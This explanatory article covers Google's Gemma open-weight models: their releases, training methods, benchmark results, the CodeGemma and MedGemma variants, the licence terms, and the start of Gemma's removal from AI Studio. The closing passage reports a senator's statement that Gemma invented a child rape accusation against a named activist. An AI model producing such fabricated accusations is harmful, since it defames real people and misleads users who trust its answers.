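# Google's Gemma open-weight models: releases, licence and safety approach

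## The first Gemma release, February 2024

Gemma is a family of language models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Anyone who accepts Google's terms may download the models, run them on their own hardware and modify them. Google released the first two, the text models Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on 21 February 2024. It built them from the research behind Gemini, the larger models it sells access to. Several generations have followed. The most recent, Gemma 4, was released in April 2026 in four sizes, for hardware ranging from hobbyist boards to workstations, as The Next Web reported in *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026).

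### What Google gave away

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers it uses to compute those probabilities are its weights, or parameters, and training finds good values for them. WRAL TechWire's *Google Is Giving Away Some of the AI That Powers Chatbots*, a syndicated New York Times story, reported that training typically takes hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the finished weights can use the model without paying for that training.

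Google published each size in two variants. The pretrained model was trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. The instruction-tuned model was trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Developers who want a chatbot start from the instruction-tuned model. Researchers, and companies with their own data, often prefer the pretrained model, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune it (train it further on new data).

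Most people who use a language model don't have its weights. They send text to the company's servers through a website or an API, a connection for programs. On its servers the company can filter and log what goes in and out, replace the model overnight and cut off a customer. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's laptop. *Gemma*, the technical report on the models (Mesnard, Hardin, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that Gemma lacks the layer of filtering an API allows and that the release is irreversible. In the week of Gemma's release, Google also faced criticism because Gemini's image generator had drawn racially diverse Nazis, for which it apologised. *Google ships it* (Lambert, 2024) covered both stories. Google could correct the image generator on its own servers, but a comparable fault in Gemma would stay in every copy already downloaded.

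On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that one of the biggest benefits of running your own model is that no update can break prompts you have carefully tested (Willison, 2024). But open weights also make misuse harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

Google called Gemma an "open model" rather than "open source". The established definition of open source requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, and Gemma's terms forbade certain uses. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) explained that open models offer free access to the weights, while the rules on use, redistribution and ownership of variants differ between models. Google also withheld the pretraining data and pretraining code, releasing only the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning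 the models. Fast Company noted this in *Breaking down Gemma, Google's new open-source AI model*, although its headline, like much of the press coverage, wrongly called Gemma open source. Reuters reported more carefully in *Gemma* (2024) that Google had stopped short of fully open source. Lambert, a researcher who trains open models himself, gave Google credit for avoiding the term and preferred "open weights", which is plainer and more exact than "open model".

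### Why Google released the weights

Google had long published its research. Its researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and later released BERT and T5, language models that other researchers built on for years. According to the New York Times story, OpenAI's success with ChatGPT then made Google more secretive. Google kept the weights of Gemini, its answer to ChatGPT, private.

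Meanwhile, other companies were giving model weights away. Meta released its Llama models in 2023, despite protests from rivals who called the technology poorly understood and perhaps dangerous. The French startup Mistral followed with Mistral 7B, a small model that many developers liked. These releases caused some alarm inside Google. Tech Brew (2024) recalled a leaked 2023 memo in which a senior Google engineer worried that open alternatives were "quietly eating our lunch".

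At the launch, Google's managers spoke fairly openly about their reasons for releasing Gemma, and the reasons they gave were mostly commercial. Developers had told the company that they used both open and closed models, paying for a closed one only where they needed its extra abilities. Jeanine Banks, who ran Google's developer relations, told VentureBeat that a developer tries out an idea through an API, then turns to an open model to customise it. She thought it would be "perfect if Google could be the only provider" of both. Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, said that an application using two models and a store of data runs best on a single cloud service, and that Google hoped to provide that service, as Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune in *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma*, offered first-time customers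 $300 in cloud credits and let researchers apply for a share of up to $500,000.

Mesnard and colleagues argue that access to weights lets outsiders study how models work and how safety training changes them, which is why Google released the pretrained variants along with the tuned ones. This is a real benefit, since nobody can examine a model's internals through an ordinary API, but it does not explain the timing or why Google released nothing larger than 7B. Commercial motives explain both. Google had begun charging for the most powerful version of Gemini that same month, and two small models for laptops and modest servers did not compete with it, while giving developers a reason not to settle on Llama.

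Reporters interpreted the move similarly. Kahn thought Google was at the very least "hedging its bets". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes open source with Gemini-based Gemma models* compared it with Android, the free phone system with which Google had previously won a market. The New York Times story presented the release as a sign that critics of sharing AI technology were losing ground within the industry. It overstated what Google had released, however, by saying that this included the code behind its online chatbot. The chatbot ran on Gemini, and Gemma was a smaller relative. The policy question was still far from settled. On the day of the launch, the US government's telecommunications agency opened a public consultation on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights (NTIA (2024)).

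### How Google made the models

Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, mostly English text from web pages, mathematics and computer code. The technical report listed 2 trillion tokens for Gemma 2B at launch and 3 trillion in its April 2024 revision. Google used 4,096 of its own TPU chips to train the larger model and 512 to train the smaller one.

Before training, Google used hand-written rules and automatic classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text and certain personal information. It also removed the test questions it planned to use for evaluation, so that the models could not score well by recalling answers from their training data. Towards the end of training, it raised the share of relevant, high-quality text. Lambert doubted that this last step helps users much. In his experience, it raises the pretrained model's benchmark scores, but most of the gain disappears after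 instruction tuning.

The first of two tuning stages was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good answers to prompts, some written by people and some by other models. To choose the mix of examples, Google had a larger model compare a test version's answers with a baseline's, in shuffled order, and pick the better one.

Google next trained Gemma with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People saw two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. Google used these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r, under the assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Google then adjusted Gemma to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty that grew as its token probabilities drifted from those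 of the supervised model. Without such a penalty, a model tends to produce odd text that scores well but that people don't like. Google used a variant of REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992, which Lambert took as confirmation of a rumour about the company's practice.

Gemma used Gemini's general architecture and training methods, similar data, and part of Gemini's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Unlike Gemini, which also handled images and sound, Gemma took only text. Gemini worked in many languages, but Google did not train Gemma for strong multilingual performance and tuned it only on English.

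The borrowed tokenizer makes the models larger. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, and for each entry Gemma 7B stores 3,072 numbers and Gemma 2B stores 2,048. These numbers add 787 million weights to the larger model, bringing its total to 8.5 billion. "It's really 8B parameters," wrote Lambert, who suspected that Google wanted the model to be grouped with the popular 7B ones. In Gemma 2B they make up a fifth of the 2.5 billion weights, a large share given that an English-only model will seldom use many of the entries.

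A transformer stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache, which saves it from recomputing them for each new token. This cache takes up memory on top of the model's weights. For each token, Gemma 7B stores 16 pairs of keys and values in each of its 28 layers, and each key or value is 256 numbers long, which comes to 2 × 28 × 16 × 256, or 229,376 numbers. Both models have a context limit of 8,192 tokens, so at two bytes per number, a full cache in Gemma 7B takes about 3.8 gigabytes. Gemma 2B has 18 layers and stores only one pair in each, shared by its eight attention heads, so its full cache takes about 0.15 gigabytes. Google intended the 2B for CPUs and on-device use, where memory is often limited.

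### How well they performed

Mesnard and colleagues compared the pretrained Gemma models with Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 on 18 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Scores for seven representative benchmarks follow, as percentages.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level | 45.3 | 62.5 | 42.3 | 64.3 |
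| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems told in words | 14.6 | 35.4 | 17.7 | 46.4 |
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics competitions | 2.5 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 24.3 |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass automatic tests | 12.8 | 26.2 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 77.2 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 81.2 |
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | 72.1 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
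| BBH | Work through puzzles of logic and language | 32.6 | 56.1 | 35.2 | 55.1 |

Google's main claim was that Gemma beat similar-sized open models on 11 of the 18 tests. One of those was actually a tie, since Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B both scored 83.2 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Some of the wins were narrow, such as the 0.2-point lead on HellaSwag. Google considered Meta's licence too restrictive to run Llama 2 itself, so it used Meta's published scores.

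Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, also ran its own tests of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, five of which overlap with Google's list. The winner was different on three of the five. Gemma's lead on MMLU shrank from 1.8 points to 0.4, but its lead on GSM8K, a mathematics test, grew from 11 points to 13. Hugging Face also singled out mathematics when it announced that Gemma 7B had taken second place among the pretrained models on its leaderboard. Small models' scores depend heavily on the exact wording of a prompt, so a gap of a point or two between them means little. Gemma 7B was clearly better at mathematics, probably better at code, and otherwise about level with Mistral.

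Gemma 7B's lead over Llama 2 is large but easier to explain. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, a third as many as Google used for Gemma 7B, and Lambert argued that a fair comparison should consider the amount of training text as well as model size. His impression of Gemma 2B was more mixed. It beat the much larger Llama 2 7B in mathematics and code but lost to it on MMLU and general knowledge.

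Benchmarks of this kind are a poor measure of how a tuned model behaves in conversation, so Google also had people compare answers from Gemma and from Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, Mistral's tuned model. Google chose about 1,000 prompts for creative writing, coding and following instructions. The original Gemma 7B won 42.5% of the comparisons, tied 18.4% and lost 39.1%. Google counted each tie as half a win, which gave a win rate of 51.7%, with a margin of error that includes 50%. Gemma 2B's win rate was 41.6%. The revised Gemma 1.1 7B reached 61.2% against the same opponent, which suggests that the original's weakness in conversation came at least partly from its tuning.

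Gemma could not compete with larger open models such as Llama 2 70B and Mistral's Mixtral when it was released in February 2024, according to The Decoder. On MMLU, Gemma 7B scored 25 points below the 89.8% that the benchmark's makers estimated for human experts, a mark Google's own Gemini Ultra had already passed. Epoch AI's *Gemma 7B* page, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, ranks the model 13th of 40 at its release and 216th of the 248 models the institute now tracks.

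## Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and the specialised models

Google followed the first Gemma models with three more generations in just over two years. The largest model grew from about 8 billion weights to 31 billion. The context length, the most text a model can process at once, increased by a factor of up to 32.

| Release | Date | Sizes | Input | Context length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 2B, 7B | Text | 8,192 |
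| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 (2B later that summer) | 2B, 9B, 27B | Text | 8,192 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Text and images (1B: text only) | 128K (1B: 32K) |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 (12B: 3 June 2026) | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B, 31B | Text and images; E2B, E4B and 12B also take audio | 128K (E2B, E4B) or 256K |

K stands for 1,024, so 128K is 131,072 tokens. The E in E2B stands for "effective", because more than half of the model's 5 billion weights are in lookup tables that need little computation. The 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 3.8 billion of its weights for any one token. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the 12B, a late addition, as a model for laptops.

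Google wanted most of these models to run on a single machine, which limited their size. Training them for longer was also bringing smaller gains. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the second generation, notes that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve by less than one or two percent. Google looked instead for a way to make the models learn more from each token.

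### Learning from a larger model

Ordinary pretraining raises the probability a model gives to the token that came next in the text. If the text is "The cat sat on the mat", training treats "sofa" as no better a guess for the last word than "seventeen".

Knowledge distillation replaces the single correct token with the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to all of them. The small model, or student, learns to match these. After a given context c, training reduces the loss

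−Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, P_T is the teacher's probability and P_S the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "mat" 70%, "sofa" 20% and "floor" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.89. It would fall to 0.80, its lowest possible value, if the student matched the teacher exactly.

Google trained the 27B version of Gemma 2 from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, and used distillation to train the 9B version on 8 trillion and the 2B version on 2 trillion. The two smaller models were trained on over 50 times as much text as is optimal for their size under the usual theory of how to spend a fixed amount of computing power. That theory doesn't include the cost of running the finished model, so extra training can be worth it for a model that many people will run.

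The engineers tested distillation by training two 2B models on the same 500 billion tokens, one from scratch and one with a 7B teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the one trained from scratch averaged 60.3. In further tests on models with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion weights, distillation lowered perplexity by two points each time, for example from 17 to 15 for the largest. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) These tests fairly compare what a model learns from the same text with and without a teacher, but they leave out the computation needed to run the teacher over all of that text.

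The engineers also cited the finished models as evidence. Gemma 2 2B averaged 48.7 across 17 benchmarks, against 44.2 for Gemma 1 2B, despite training on a third less text. This is weaker evidence because Google had also changed the architecture. The new model did worse on HumanEval, which tests writing short Python functions, scoring 20.1 against the old model's 22.0.

Google trained all four sizes of Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, and using a probability for each of them at every position in trillions of tokens would take a great deal of computation. Google therefore sampled 256 tokens per position, about 0.1% of the vocabulary, favouring those to which the teacher gave higher probabilities. It set the teacher's probabilities for all other tokens to zero and rescaled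 the remaining 256 to add up to one.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also tests the common advice that a small student model learns better from a fairly small teacher. This held for short training runs, but in longer ones the larger teacher gave better results. The report suggests that weaker teachers may have done better in earlier studies because they kept the student from fitting its training data too closely, which outweighed the benefit of a better teacher.

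### Longer texts and images in less memory

A longer context needs more memory for the KV cache. In Gemma 1, every layer used global attention, which draws on the whole text, so every layer had to store keys and values for every token. In Gemma 2, Google made every other layer local. These layers draw on only the most recent 4,096 tokens and can discard the rest. Gemma 3 has five local layers for each global one, and the local layers cover only 1,024 tokens.

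If all six layers were global, they would store 6 × 32,768 = 196,608 token entries for a text of 32,768 tokens. In Gemma 3, five local layers store 1,024 each and one global layer stores 32,768, for a total of 37,888, or about 19% of the all-global figure. Gemma 2's pattern would have needed 56%. At the full 128K, Gemma 3's share falls to 17%, and it can never go below one sixth because the global layer still stores every token.

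The model can still use the beginning of a long text, because each global layer draws on the whole text and passes the information to the local layers above it. In Google's tests, perplexity hardly changed even with seven local layers for each global one. But most tokens are predictable from the few sentences before them, so perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model can find one detail in a long document.

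A harder test requires a model to find the right one of eight similar passages in a text of up to 128K tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 13.5 out of 100 for Gemma 3 27B and 66.4 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 31B has the same five-to-one pattern, so the pattern alone cannot explain Gemma 3's poor result. Gemma 3 could accept a text of 128K tokens but could not necessarily use all of it.

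The weights of Gemma 3 27B also take up 54 GB of memory at the usual two bytes each, more than any consumer graphics card has. Google also published quantized versions, which store each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, the 27B model needs 14.1 GB, plus memory for the cache. Quantizing makes a model somewhat worse, so Google used distillation again, training these versions for about 5,000 further steps to match the original model's token probabilities.

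Gemma 3 processes images through SigLIP, a separate network of about 400 million weights. SigLIP takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and converts it into 256 vectors, which the language model handles like tokens, so an image takes up as much of the context as a couple of paragraphs of text. Resizing a long receipt or a wide chart to a square can make small print unreadable, so Google added an optional step that cuts such images into several crops and processes each separately. This step raised the 27B model's score on questions about infographics from 59.4 to 76.4.

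Google had already joined SigLIP to Gemma in PaliGemma, a 2024 model for tasks such as describing images. Its successor, PaliGemma 2, combines SigLIP with the Gemma 2 models, and Google's *Gemma Open Models* page recommends it as a base for fine-tuning. Gemma 3n, a 2025 version of Gemma 3 for phones and laptops, also accepts audio.

### How much the models improved

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0 on competition mathematics, up from 55.6 for its Gemma 2 27B counterpart. The score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, rose from 56.9 to 67.5, but the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose only from 9.2 to 10.0. In the last stage of training, Google rewarded Gemma 3 for correct answers to mathematics problems and for code that ran properly. Such rewards can improve a model's reasoning, but they don't give it more facts.

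Google also said that the 4B version of Gemma 3 was competitive with Gemma 2 27B. The 4B outperformed the larger model in mathematics, where it scored 75.6, but did worse elsewhere. It was 13 points behind on MMLU-Pro and solved 12.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 20.4% for the larger model.

Gemma 4 was a larger improvement. Google added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2 on AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, where Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8. On a newer version of LiveCodeBench, the scores were 80.0 and 29.1. Even E2B, which can run on a phone, scored higher than Gemma 3 27B on both, though it remained behind on MMLU-Pro. Part of the gain requires longer outputs, since the model may write a lot of reasoning before its answer. Google also switched to a standard open-source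 licence with Gemma 4.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed Arena, instead measures which models' answers people prefer. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on the Elo scale from chess. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests.

In March 2025, a few days before its release, Gemma 3 27B shared ninth place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, with a preliminary score of 1338. Gemma 2 27B had 1220, a 118-point difference that means voters should prefer the newer model about 66% of the time. Gemma 3 27B also scored above the 1318 of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights.

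By 19 June 2026, Gemma 3 27B had fallen to 157th place, while Gemma 4 31B was 43rd with a score of 1451. Gemma 3's score had risen to 1366 although its weights had not changed, because scores depend on which other models are in the pool and who is voting. Scores from different dates are therefore not directly comparable. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B led Gemma 3 27B by 85 points, which means it would be expected to win 62% of votes between the two. It trailed the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, by 57 points, a small gap for a model of its size. However, voters judge whether they like an answer and may not notice that it is wrong.

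### CodeGemma

Google also released models adapted from Gemma for particular jobs, such as code and medicine. In *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, it announced the release of ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, and Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying Gemma's internals.

CodeGemma came out on 9 April 2024, less than two months after the first Gemma. Programmers often write in the middle of a file, with code above and below the cursor. A model trained only to continue a text does not use the code below, so it may, for example, give a variable a different name from the one later lines already use.

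Zhao, Hui, Howland and colleagues (2024) describe the remedy, fill-in-the-middle training, in *CodeGemma*. They split a piece of code into a beginning, a middle and an end, put the middle last and added special markers between the parts. The model still trains on next-token prediction, but it processes the code on both sides of the middle before predicting the middle itself. They did this with 80% of the examples, and with 90% for a revised 2B model in May 2024. They also put related files from the same project, such as a program and its tests, into one example so that the model would learn to use code from other files.

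Google made the CodeGemma models by training the pretrained Gemma models on another 500 billion tokens, or a trillion for the revised 2B. The 2B was trained only on code, and the 7B on a mixture with 20% ordinary text. The pretrained 7B's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose from 32.3% to 44.5%, and the revised instruction-tuned version reached 60.4%. However, the pretrained 7B's score on competition mathematics problems fell from 24.3% to 19.9%.

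The 2B was the more distinctive product because it was fast, and programmers will not wait long for a suggestion while typing. It filled in single missing lines correctly 78.4% of the time, nearly matching the 80.0% of DeepSeek Coder, a rival of similar size, in little more than half the time. CodeGemma 7B scored 76.1% on the same task. The 7B was better at filling gaps of several lines, with 58.4% against 51.4%, but its first instruction-tuned version scored only 20.1%. Tuning the model for conversation had greatly reduced its ability to fill gaps, so developers had to choose the right variant for the task.

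### MedGemma

MedGemma, released in 2025, is a version of Gemma 3 for medical text and images. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025) mainly covers a 4B model that accepts both text and images and a 27B model that accepts only text. Google also released a 27B model that accepts images.

To make the 4B, Google first trained SigLIP on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text. About 32.6 million of these were small patches of magnified tissue samples. The remaining 635,000 included about 231,000 chest X-rays with their reports, 199,000 photographs of the retina and 51,000 of skin conditions. Google then continued pretraining the language model so that it would work with the altered SigLIP. Medical images made up a tenth of the training mixture. Finally, Google used distillation on medical exam questions, including 200,000 generated by a larger model, and reinforcement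 learning on images. The text-only 27B went through only this final stage.

On tests that Google kept out of development, MedGemma improved on plain Gemma 3 by 15.5 to 18.1% at recognising findings in chest X-rays and by 2.6 to 10% at answering medical questions with images. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the 4B model scored 64.4% and the 27B model 85.3%.

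Version 1.5 of the 4B model followed in 2026. It can take a CT or MRI scan as a series of up to 85 slices, and a whole microscope slide as up to 126 patches. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports a MedQA score of 69.1%. Accuracy on questions about patient records rose from 67.6% to 89.6%, but Google had added records of that kind to the training data, so a large gain was to be expected. Some scores fell. The largest drop was on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, from 72.3 to 59.8.

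In the same tests, specialisation gave MedGemma 1.5 an advantage over general models on retinal images but not on medical exam questions. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size from Alibaba, beat it on MedQA with 76.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 95.1%. In grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, MedGemma 1.5 scored 76.8%, compared with 63.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41.9% for Qwen. The ordinary training data for general models includes plenty of medical text but few retinal images.

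Google warns in its documentation that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical grade", and the report on version 1.5 adds that nobody should deploy it without further clinical fine-tuning. An independent study, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), supports this caution. It tested several open-weight models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma 1.5 4B answered 58.2% correctly. The text-only MedGemma 27B, which never received the X-rays, scored 55.3%, and answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%. Gemma 4 26B, a newer and larger model with no medical specialisation, scored 68.8%.

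Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with another patient's while leaving the question unchanged. When the new image called for the opposite answer, MedGemma changed only 53.5% of the answers it had originally got right, so it was using the image, but not reliably. It performed this poorly even though the X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection Google had used to train it. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and none of the AI systems scored above 73%. Fine-tuning might narrow the gap, but a hospital would have to do it and test the result itself.

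### Downloads

In May 2025, Omar Sanseviero of Google DeepMind announced that Gemma had passed 150 million downloads (Tech Economy, *Google's Gemma Hits 150 Million Downloads, But Licensing Limits Commercial Use*, 2025). Developers had published more than 70,000 variants on Hugging Face. Meta's Llama, which was released a year before Gemma, had reached 1.2 billion downloads by then, according to Digi Bangla Tech News' *Gemma Gains Ground*.

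Google announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) that Gemma had reached a billion downloads in August 2026. If this total and the earlier one count the same things, downloads rose from about 10 million a month in Gemma's first 15 months to about 55 million a month in the next 15. The number of variants grew much less, to just over 100,000, so most of the growth in downloads probably came from people running existing models rather than making new ones. Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models that month.

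TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* points out that Google did not explain how it counted downloads or break the total down by model, year or platform. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company's servers may download the same model every time they restart, adding thousands to the total. An app with millions of users, however, may need only one download. The total also omits the copies of Gemma that Google builds into Android and Chrome, which may well reach more people than the downloaded copies.

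Individual projects show more clearly how people use the models. Farabet and Lacombe mention a Yale and Google model for interpreting single-cell data, which led to a possible cancer treatment that researchers then confirmed in living cells. They also mention outpatient triage with MedGemma at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, and an Indian government health app in which Gemma 4 converts medical reports into a standard format. The app has more than 100 million downloads, but Google did not say how many users have had Gemma process a report.

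## The Gemma licence and Google's control after release

Google released the weights of Gemma 1, 2 and 3 under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, a contract that people accept by using, modifying or sharing any part of a model, wherever they got their copy. Someone who uses Gemma for an employer also accepts the terms on the employer's behalf and promises that they have the authority to do so.

### What the terms allow and forbid

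The licence gives developers broad permission to run, copy, modify and share the models and to build commercial products on them. Developers don't have to publish their changes or their training data, and they may add their own terms to a modified version if these don't conflict with Google's. Google's competitors may also use Gemma, whereas Meta's Llama 2 licence excluded Meta's largest rivals, as Kahn noted.

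Anyone who shares Gemma, modified or not, must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their agreement with the recipient. Recipients who share it further must do the same, so in principle the restrictions reach every copy. Google also counts providing access through a website or an API as sharing, so a company that runs Gemma on its own server for customers has nearly the same duties as one that gives them the model file.

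Google claims no rights in Gemma's output and makes users solely responsible for it, but it claims control over some models trained on that output. The terms define a Model Derivative as a modified Gemma, a work based on Gemma, or any other model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". If a laboratory uses Gemma to answer 100,000 questions and then trains its own model to answer the same way, the new model is a Model Derivative. Every restriction applies to it, even though it contains none of Gemma's weights. A spam filter trained on emails labelled by Gemma probably falls outside the definition, because its maker isn't trying to make it perform like Gemma.

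Google would find this clause hard to enforce. If the laboratory publishes the answers, someone who has never used Gemma or agreed to its terms can train a model on them. The legal basis for controlling weights is also uncertain. *AI* (2024), by RedMonk, an industry analyst firm with Google as a client, pointed out that copyright, the basis of open-source licences, may not cover the numerical parts of a model. If it doesn't, Google has only a contract, which normally binds only the people who accepted it.

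Google lists the forbidden uses in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, dated 21 February 2024. Much of it covers things already illegal in most countries, such as child sexual abuse material, malware, phishing, copyright infringement and defamation. It also bans things that are often legal, including pornography, sexual chatbots and automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as finance, employment, housing and insurance.

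Some of the policy's wording is loose. The ban on automated decisions comes under a heading about content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so a bank and Google could disagree over whether it covers an honest automated credit check. The policy also forbids attempts to get around safety filters, with no exception for research. Read literally, this would stop some of the outside safety research that Google gave as a reason for releasing the weights.

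The Gemma licence lets Google restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes violates the terms. Google may also end the agreement, without a warning period, with anyone who breaches any term, and that person must then delete every copy of Gemma and every Model Derivative they control. Google may update the Prohibited Use Policy too, so it could later forbid a use that it allowed when a company built its product. The company might argue that its agreement with Google was complete on the day it accepted, and one clause gives some support to that reading.

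The terms changed little over two years. The original version of February 2024 required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison disliked this because he valued having a copy that doesn't change, but he then found a similar clause in the licence for the image model Stable Diffusion. Google had dropped this requirement by 1 April 2024. The version of 24 March 2025 defines "Gemma" by a list of models in an appendix, whereas earlier versions relied on whatever Google's website listed. On 1 April 2026, Google added a note directing Gemma 4 users to a different licence. The use restrictions, the definition of Model Derivative and Google's right to terminate have stayed the same since April 2024.

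### A small firm's duties and risks

Consider a firm of five people that makes a phone app for letting agents. It fine-tunes Gemma 3 4B on its own collection of letters, and the app uses the result to draft replies to tenants. The fine-tuned model is a Model Derivative, and the firm distributes it by putting it on customers' phones. It must therefore:

- include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in its customer agreement, and notify customers that the model is subject to them
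- give every customer a copy of the Gemma Terms of Use
- put a prominent notice in each file it has modified
- add a text file called "Notice" with a sentence that Google prescribes.

If the firm ran the model on a server instead, it could leave out the Notice file. Either way, it gets no right to use Google's trademarks. Google's *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines* ask developers not to put "gemma" in a model's name, so "LetterWriter, based on Gemma 3" would be safer than "Gemma LetterWriter".

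The paperwork might take an afternoon. The firm faces a larger risk from what customers do with the app and what the model writes. If an agent uses the app to reject applicants automatically, that may be a housing decision the policy forbids, and the policy prohibits the firm from allowing such uses as well as from engaging in them. If the app drafts a letter that falsely accuses a tenant of theft, the tenant may sue the agent or the firm. Google supplies the model without warranty and disclaims liability as far as the law permits, so the firm could not expect Google to help with the cost. If Google terminated the agreement over a breach, the firm would have to withdraw its app and delete a model it had paid to fine-tune. Any dispute with Google would go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

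Google would first have to learn of the breach, though. The model can run offline, and the weights file doesn't send data to Google or give Google a way to disable it. For an honest firm, the licence is more likely to cause problems earlier, when a customer's lawyers read the terms before buying. VentureBeat reported that Google's custom licence had pushed many companies towards models from Mistral or Alibaba.

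### Why Google avoided the term "open source"

Google defended its choice of words on the day of the first release. It wrote that a lack of restrictions is a benefit of open source but raises risks when the user is malicious, so it wanted developers to agree to avoid harmful uses. It also argued that open-source concepts can't always be applied directly to AI, and gave derived works and author attribution as examples of concepts that needed clarifying. RedMonk commended Google for its precision and noted that it had not hurt the company, because people still saw Gemma as an open release.

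In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open source, argued against use restrictions like those in Llama 2's licence. That licence limited commercial use for some users and banned certain purposes for everyone. Gemma's terms only ban certain purposes, but either kind of restriction disqualifies a licence under the OSI's definition.

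The Open Source Initiative (OSI) opposes use restrictions mainly because nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, spread to medical devices, aircraft and rockets because its licence did not restrict what it could be used for. The OSI objects even to a rule that users must obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Google's terms contain such a rule. A journalist who used Gemma to criticise the government in a country that bans such criticism would arguably breach those terms.

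*State of the Source at ATO 2025* (Toscano, 2025) raised the more practical objection that some AI licences link to acceptable-use policies on other web pages. Companies can change these policies, which makes them hard for users to track. The examples were the licences for DeepSeek and Grok, but Google's policy works the same way. Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University working with the OSI, had also examined about 20,000 models found by searching Hugging Face for "open" and "open source". Nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence. If developers of Gemma variants are as careless, many copies are circulating without the restrictions that should accompany them.

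Google's argument about unsettled concepts weakened on 28 October 2024, when the OSI published the first version of its Open Source AI Definition. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, the definition covers trained models and their weights, and requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share them. Google still released Gemma 3 under its own terms less than five months later. Its remaining argument, about misuse, is only as strong as the restrictions are effective. Careful companies pay for legal review to comply with restrictions that fraudsters ignore, though the restrictions do give Google grounds to act against offenders it can identify.

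### The withdrawal from AI Studio

In autumn 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models. The dispute behind this began at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 29 October. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, that Gemma had invented a child rape accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Erickson replied that "hallucinations" were a known issue in language models and that Google was working hard to mitigate them.

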